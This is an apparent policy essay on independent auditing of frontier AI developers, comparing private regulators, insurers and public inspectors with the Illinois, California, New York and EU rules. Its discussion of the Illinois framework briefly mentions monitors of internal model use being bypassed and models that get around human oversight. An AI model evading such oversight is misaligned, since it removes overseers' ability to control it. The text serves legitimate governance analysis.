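Hadfield and Clark discuss several ways the market could fail. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, there may not be enough work to support competing regulators. The frontier is close to this situation, even though testing frontier models is their main worked example. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for developers to switch regulators, but this second measure would also make it easier to leave a strict one.

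Private regulators would have more clients if they sold their services in several countries. In another example, seven firms regulate facial recognition and each country licenses the ones it trusts. A company could then satisfy several countries through one regulator, without those countries agreeing on common rules. Selling across borders would help in markets with many companies, but it would not create more frontier developers.

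Hadfield and Clark also warn that governments may not pay for proper oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, American aviation regulators relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate. Private regulators reduce the number of organisations a government has to watch, perhaps from 1,000 companies to ten regulators, but the government still needs enough experts to recognise poor work.

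IVOs would have the narrower job of verifying that a product meets the government's outcomes, such as child safety or human control of a system. Fathom expects companies to seek verification voluntarily. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Fathom's Shana Mansbach said companies might do so because verification would clarify their legal liability, make it easier to get insurance, and help them win customers.

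The legal benefit is the most controversial. Verification would create a *rebuttable presumption* that the company had met a heightened standard of care, an approach California's SB 813 also explored. If someone sued over harm from the product, the court would start by assuming that the company had been careful, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise. A careless IVO could therefore do damage, because the person challenging its certificate will usually have much less information than the company. The benefit also gives companies a reason to choose the least demanding IVO.

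Others on the panel doubted that companies would seek verification. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese specialist in AI policy, thought executives were unlikely to do so without a clear economic benefit. He suggested that governments could provide one by buying only verified systems.

### Insurers

An insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it has a direct financial reason to want an accurate audit. It could make cover depend on an audit by a firm it chooses, and a developer that wanted to drop a strict auditor would then have to look for another insurer. Gregory Allen, who chaired the panel, said that aerospace companies already need a recognised quality certificate, AS9100, to get insurance. According to Digital Watch, Mansbach said that insurers were refusing to cover products that use AI. A few specialists, such as the AI Underwriting Company, do offer cover.

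The policy limit weakens this incentive for the worst risks. If an audit reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, it saves society $100 million on average. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million saves only $1 million, and would lose money on an audit that cost more. The insurer could also exclude catastrophes from the policy, or charge a higher premium if that is cheaper than investigating.

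An insurer also has little reason to publish what it learns, since a rival could use it to set its own prices. The largest developers may be able to do without insurance unless the law requires it. Insurer-led audits are therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as a hospital's claims over faulty summaries of patient records, than to the rare disasters that people fear most from frontier models.

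### Public testers and resident inspectors

A government can also do the work itself, either through an institute that tests models, as Britain does, or through inspectors with legal powers to enter the company. The developer could not replace either one for reporting unfavourable findings. But a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed, and buys that industry's products, has conflicts of interest too.

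Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the American government should secure permanent access for third-party evaluators rather than send its own inspectors. He thinks the government lacks the necessary experts, and that departments are competing to control AI policy, so skills built in one could go to waste if another won. He also expects a developer's staff to talk less freely to officials than to evaluators they already know, and he objects in principle to placing government agents inside private companies.

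Leicht's points about expertise and rivalry between departments are persuasive about what to do first, but the objection in principle is weaker. The United States already places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners inside large banks, under laws that define their work. The evaluators in Leicht's plan would also have a direct line to the government, which could intervene through a phone call from the White House. Clear legal limits might protect companies better than this looser arrangement.

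Leicht concedes that the familiarity he values could make evaluators too friendly. He suggests rotating them and supporting more organisations, but accepts that the government would still have to oversee them and would need some expertise of its own. A self-regulatory body could manage the arrangement, as FINRA does for American brokers, though he says many observers expect an AI version to be weak. Evaluators might later join a private system of licensed bodies, or the government might absorb some of them.

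### Which tasks suit a public body

These designs can be combined, because different parts of an audit need different kinds of auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of oversight, most of them American, including those for aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market.

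The study turns this pattern into three steps. The first is to ask how critical the audit is, since critical work needs an auditor that the company does not choose. The second is to ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. The third is to use those answers to decide between a public body, an auditor appointed by a public body, and one selected by the company.

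| Task | Suggested auditor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box or white-box tests for critical risks | Public body, or experts it appoints | Severe risks and sensitive information |
| Checks of a developer's governance | Private firms under public oversight | Established methods from other industries |
| Most security audits | Private firms under public oversight | Existing expertise, though some work is too sensitive |
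| Standard black-box benchmarks | Private firms under public oversight | Less sensitive, and competition may improve the tests |

Stein and colleagues' method shows what governments have done, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how well it worked. They assume that an auditor suited to an industry's conditions will do a better job. Aviation is a warning against relying too much on that assumption, since it ranks among the industries with the most public involvement, yet the oversight of Boeing failed. How a public body uses its powers matters as well as how many it has.

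The study estimates that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of staff, and that a single threat might occupy up to a dozen auditors. Assigning a dozen people to each of four threats at each of five developers would take 240 auditors if all the work happened at once. At $250,000 a person, 300 staff would cost $75 million a year. That is more than seven times the maximum that Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, but close to what IFP wants for the institute's successor.

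Stein and colleagues call their staffing figures rough. They scaled staff numbers from other industries to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which was $25 billion. Revenue has grown a great deal since, but a developer that doubles its sales does not need twice as many auditors. The mix of skills may be easier to judge than the number of staff. More than 70 per cent of the staff in the Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams are technical specialists, and a public body that tested models itself would probably need a similar share.

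### What happens after the report

Stein and colleagues left enforcement out of their study, but an independent auditor achieves little if nobody has to respond to her findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The Belfer Center's study of outside evaluations looked to food, drugs, energy, transport and finance for ways to make companies respond. American rules in these industries offer several models.

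| Industry | What follows an adverse finding | Who follows it up |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Accredited auditors of foreign food facilities must immediately report conditions that could seriously endanger public health | The Food and Drug Administration can act on the report |
| Drugs | A warning letter normally asks the manufacturer to reply within 15 working days with its corrections | The agency closes the matter after it has checked them |
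| Nuclear energy | The regulator can require a plant operator to explain a violation, its correction and the date of compliance in writing | Inspectors can check the correction on site |
| Transport | The Department of Transportation must answer accident investigators' recommendations within 90 days, with reasons if it refuses | The investigators track whether each recommendation is still open |
| Finance | An audit firm has 12 months to fix weaknesses that the supervisor finds in its quality control | The supervisor publishes the weaknesses if the firm fails to fix them |

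The transport rule is probably the easiest to adapt to AI, because accident investigators, like most AI evaluators, cannot order anyone to act. A similar rule might give a developer 30 days to answer any finding that met a fixed standard of seriousness. The developer could report a fix, dispute the finding with evidence, or accept the risk and explain why. Readers could then distinguish flaws the developer had quietly fixed from those it had ignored, which was not possible in the Belfer study.

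Publishing the answer immediately could help attackers if the flaw had not been fixed. The finance rule suggests keeping the details confidential for a fixed period and publishing them if the developer does not fix the problem in time. Twelve months would be too long for a model that may have a successor by then, so an AI version would need a shorter limit. It would also need an exception for flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix.

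Developers could also meet a duty to reply by sending a page of standard phrases. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to decide when a finding was closed, ideally after the original evaluator or a second team had repeated the test. Repeating the test would require access to the model after the report came out, which voluntary contracts do not guarantee.

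## Laws and agreements that give outside assessors a role

A law can require a developer to give outside assessors more access than it would agree to in a contract. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest frontier developers. California has passed laws about auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one, and New York relies on disclosure. Courts cannot enforce the promises made by the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September.

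### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Act defines a *large frontier developer* as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). That much compute is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and would occupy every chip in Isambard-AI for about 17 months, so the Act leaves out universities and most start-ups.

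A large frontier developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report on each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, it must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has met these duties.

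The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as the security of model weights and the response to incidents, but the Act sets no minimum for how good the safeguards must be. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a monitor will cover all internal use of a model. An auditor who finds a research team bypassing the monitor must report a material deviation and explain it. If the company promises only to monitor internal use "where appropriate", the auditor may have no deviation to report. She must still assess the company's internal controls in detail, so she might still criticize a vague framework.

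The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the audit's result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. Since the Act allows fees, "financial interest" presumably means something like shares or a loan. If so, a consultancy could audit a developer whose products it helps to sell.

The Illinois Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier safety, but it does not provide for anyone to license them, repeat their work or fine them for leniency. Nor does it require certification or compulsory rotation, though these did not prevent false reports in Gujarat. The lead auditor must sign the report, which puts their reputation at stake.

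The auditor's right of access is stronger than most voluntary contracts provide. It covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the provision doesn't mention models or staff, so an auditor who wanted to stage attacks on the monitor or question its engineers might have to argue that the Act entitles her to. The developer can also require her to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend her conclusions later, and a second auditor could not retrace her work.

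Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The Act still exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials might obtain one another way, such as through a lawsuit.

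A bad audit finding does not require the developer to fix anything. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so the report could help the attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties. An audit at the second of the proposed assurance levels might cost $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine would.

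### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two bills on AI audits in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and create procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the agency must certify organisations by the same date, but the signed text sets the deadline only for the rules, so the first IVOs may come later.

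No developer has to hire an IVO. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to report its findings.

The bill lost its main incentive for developers in the legislature. An early version gave developers a defence against liability if an approved body had certified the product that caused the harm. A later version replaced this defence with a presumption that developers had taken reasonable care. Under the signed law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

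The other bill, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters, the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, charge them annual fees and let people report misconduct. From that date, nobody can sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Illinois requires frontier developers to hire auditors but does not regulate those auditors. California will regulate auditors, though it does not require any frontier developer to hire one. Developers may use one framework to satisfy both states, so an auditor who checks that framework for Illinois might need to register in California.

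### New York, the European Union and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's SB 53 and portions of the EU's AI Act as laws that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois took most of its definitions and thresholds from the same template and added an audit requirement. New York will therefore require developers to publish their own accounts of their safeguards, with penalties for breaking the law, but will not require an outside check.

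The EU goes further than New York, mostly through its code of practice. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the Act itself lets developers do the evaluations themselves.

Developers that sign the code also commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate such models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The code contains a safe harbour for independent evaluators who follow certain rules. Developers report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can demand changes to a model, appoint its own experts and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

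President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says it has committed to accept "independent assessments of our safety controls". OpenAI chose its four assessors and negotiated different terms with each, which shows how much freedom a signatory has.

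The table compares these instruments. A dash marks a point that the sources above do not specify.

| Instrument | Who must undergo assessment | Assessor | Measured against | Access | Who sees the report | After a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Auditor the developer hires | The Act and the developer's own framework | Materials reasonably necessary | Public and state, with redactions | Possible penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
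| California SB 813 | Nobody | State-designated IVO | Methods the IVO proposes | Left to contract | Left to contract | An audit can count as evidence in court | Criteria due January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | Registered auditor | Other state laws | — | — | — | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside assessment | None required | Disclosure duties | None required | Public sees the developer's own reports | Penalties for breaking the law | January 2027 |
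| EU AI Act and code | Models with systemic risk | Outside evaluators, if the developer signs the code | Systemic risks | Enough for the evaluation | AI Office | The Commission can demand changes or impose fines | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | External auditor | Internal controls | — | — | No legal penalty | September 2026 |

### Demand before supply

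Before Illinois acted, a firm considering training frontier auditors could not tell whether anyone would hire them. Now every large frontier developer will have to buy an audit each year from a fixed date, which should make it easier for such a firm to raise money and recruit. But there may not be enough auditors by that date.

Suppose eight developers qualify in 2028 and a thorough audit takes four person-years, which a $1 million fee would roughly cover. The developers would need 32 auditors. If only 20 qualified people are available, five developers can have a thorough audit and the other three must accept a less thorough one. The Act makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a suitable auditor, so each of the three might turn to a general audit firm that has hired a few frontier specialists as consultants, and the published reports on all eight developers could look much the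 same.

The EU code handles a shortage of outside evaluators differently, by letting a signatory go without one after a failed search. The AI Office can then see that an outside evaluation is missing, whereas a weak Illinois audit may be hard to recognise. But the exemption also gives a developer that would prefer no evaluation a reason to search half-heartedly.

The supply of auditors is even smaller if they should not check their own earlier work. For example, if METR audited OpenAI's internal monitoring under the Illinois Act, it would partly be judging changes OpenAI made in response to METR's own findings. The Act does not forbid this, and a rule against it would exclude some of the people who know the systems best.

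The governor signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, and its audit duty begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Audit firms therefore have just under 18 months from the signing to prepare, which they can do by recruiting accountants and security testers, training them in frontier AI, and practising on voluntary audits.

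Eighteen months is too short to develop an international standard. That usually takes about three years, so a standard begun on the day of signing would appear in mid-2029. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist specifically for frontier AI, so auditors will have to adapt general ones. California's criteria for IVOs might help, but they are due on the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins.

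The duty to publish and follow a framework also begins on that day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no record of Illinois compliance to examine, although large developers already have to publish similar frameworks in California. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report might not appear until late 2028 or 2029. The emergency management agency can recommend changes to the Act in its first annual report, but that report is due by 1 January 2029, perhaps before the agency has seen many audits.

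### Federal proposals and the order of the steps

The sequencing problem is worse if Congress replaces state laws with a federal system that does not yet work. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation that would require annual audits and, for the most capable models, a pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing institute. The legislation would also override (*preempt*) state laws on the same risks.

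Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that the obligations it lists have to be put in place in order. The audits need certified assessors, and some of the evaluations need methods that nobody has developed, while Congress could preempt state law with a single provision. If preemption came first, states would lose laws that already work years before federal ones could replace them. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which after four years still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

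OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this. It would introduce CAISI's duties in stages and preempt state laws once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place. But the framework could take legal effect long before CAISI had certified any assessors. Illinois handles the handover better. It lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois Act only if that rule includes incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could similarly postpone preemption until CAISI had certified enough assessors to audit every covered developer.

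Under the blueprint, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had the staff for 12 evaluations a year and developers submitted 20 models, eight could reach the public without a completed evaluation. Khan observes that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would be safer, though repeated extensions would let a government delay products by underfunding the evaluator.

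Khan also asks why the assessors should be private. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for its own staff to check, but there were only about five frontier laboratories in mid-2026. Government employees might be able to start sooner, and the developer would not be paying them. She accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors could make sense if the number of models grows.

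Stein and colleagues' comparison of American oversight systems supports her argument, since public bodies generally did more of the auditing where a few companies dominated the market. Recruitment is the main difficulty. Khan thinks competing with industry for experts would strain CAISI's budget more than computing power would, even if the budget were the roughly $100 million a year that a House draft implies.

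That draft is the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It also provides for incident reporting, but in June 2026 it was still a discussion draft and had not been formally introduced. That month, Anthropic proposed a stricter system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. An executive order from early June relies on voluntary clearance before release. None of these documents gave an outside assessor a legal right to enter a frontier developer.

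### Objections from industry and federal officials

Business groups object that the laws require an expensive service before anyone knows how to provide it properly. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, considered AI auditing immature and costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a 2025 version of AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that a California Chamber of Commerce representative called the bill "premature" at a hearing because auditors had no objective standards to follow, and warned that a registry would spread questionable audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts.

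The history of financial audit partly supports that reply. American accountants adopted their first general auditing standards in the late 1940s, more than ten years after federal law made audits compulsory for listed companies. Auditors may need to do some audits before they can agree on how to do them well. But this is a better argument for starting with limited, clearly labelled audits than for treating early audits as reliable.

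An audit is a small expense for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit would cost a developer that met the $500 million threshold at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. The state also charges covered developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, in effect a small levy that funds the state's work rather than the audits.

Costs could be a greater problem for the auditors and the states. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of API credits, donated by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Paying that much for credits would roughly double the price of many audits at the lowest assurance level. If developers donate the credits, auditors depend on them for credits as well as fees. A public body could instead buy the credits and recover the cost through a levy on all developers. California would also face substantial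 costs of its own. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a state agency estimated that the 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

Developers reasonably fear losing secrets, since an audit report could describe weaknesses that an attacker might use. Illinois addresses this by allowing redactions and confidential work on the developer's premises, but it gives the state no right to see what the developer removed. Khan recommends that a regulator hold a confidential, unredacted version of developers' safety reports so that someone can settle disputes over redactions. An emergency agency that stored several companies' secrets on its computers would attract attackers, so officials could instead read the full audit report on the developer's premises, as auditors may have to do.

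Conflict between state laws is the objection with the most support in Washington. A December 2025 executive order criticized the patchwork of state rules and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Levi and colleagues also describe the Illinois Act as part of an emerging patchwork. Conflict over audit requirements is still mostly hypothetical, because only one of the three states requires audits and all three use much the same template.

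Developers could face conflicting audit requirements if New York adopted its own audit duty with different tests. California has partly anticipated this by requiring its agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. If other states did the same, one good audit could satisfy all of them. A federal law would be simpler for developers, but the wish for uniform rules does not by itself justify removing the only compulsory audit before there is another.

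### Whether weak audits protect companies

Civil society groups worry more about how much companies could gain from a poor audit than about the burden on companies. CDT also warns that a badly designed audit system could overlook the most important sources of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. It cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

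Illinois's law covers well the risks that tests of a finished product would miss. It requires a developer's framework to address internal use, the theft of unreleased weights and models that get around human oversight. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer could pass the audit without having planned for the most serious danger. California leaves the choice of risks and tests largely to each IVO. This lets good specialists respond to new dangers, but it also lets a weak IVO choose easy tests unless the state's criteria prevent it.

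The Illinois law covers few of the harms people meet in daily life. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That definition would probably exclude a chatbot that encouraged 100 people to harm themselves in separate conversations, and a hiring tool that rejected thousands of applicants because of their race. SB 813 applies to any AI system, so an IVO could examine the hiring tool, but the employer could decline to hire an IVO. Broadening the Illinois audit would cover more harms but require more kinds of expertise from a profession that barely exists. Separate laws for employers and hospitals would probably work better for harms that depend on how they use a model.

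The final versions of both laws protect companies less than critics of assessment schemes might fear. California dropped the defence and the presumption that would have helped certified companies in court, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. The Illinois Act leaves existing rights and remedies intact, though it gives injured people no new right to sue.

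A clean report may still give a company some protection, because it may impress a jury even if the law does not treat it as proof. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. An injured person's lawyer would have to explain this difficulty to the jury while the company pointed to its auditor's signed report.

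An audit can also help someone who sues the developer. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. If the auditor warned in the report about a weakness that later caused harm, a court could order the developer to produce the report. This gives developers a reason to fix what auditors find, but also to prefer auditors who put little in writing.
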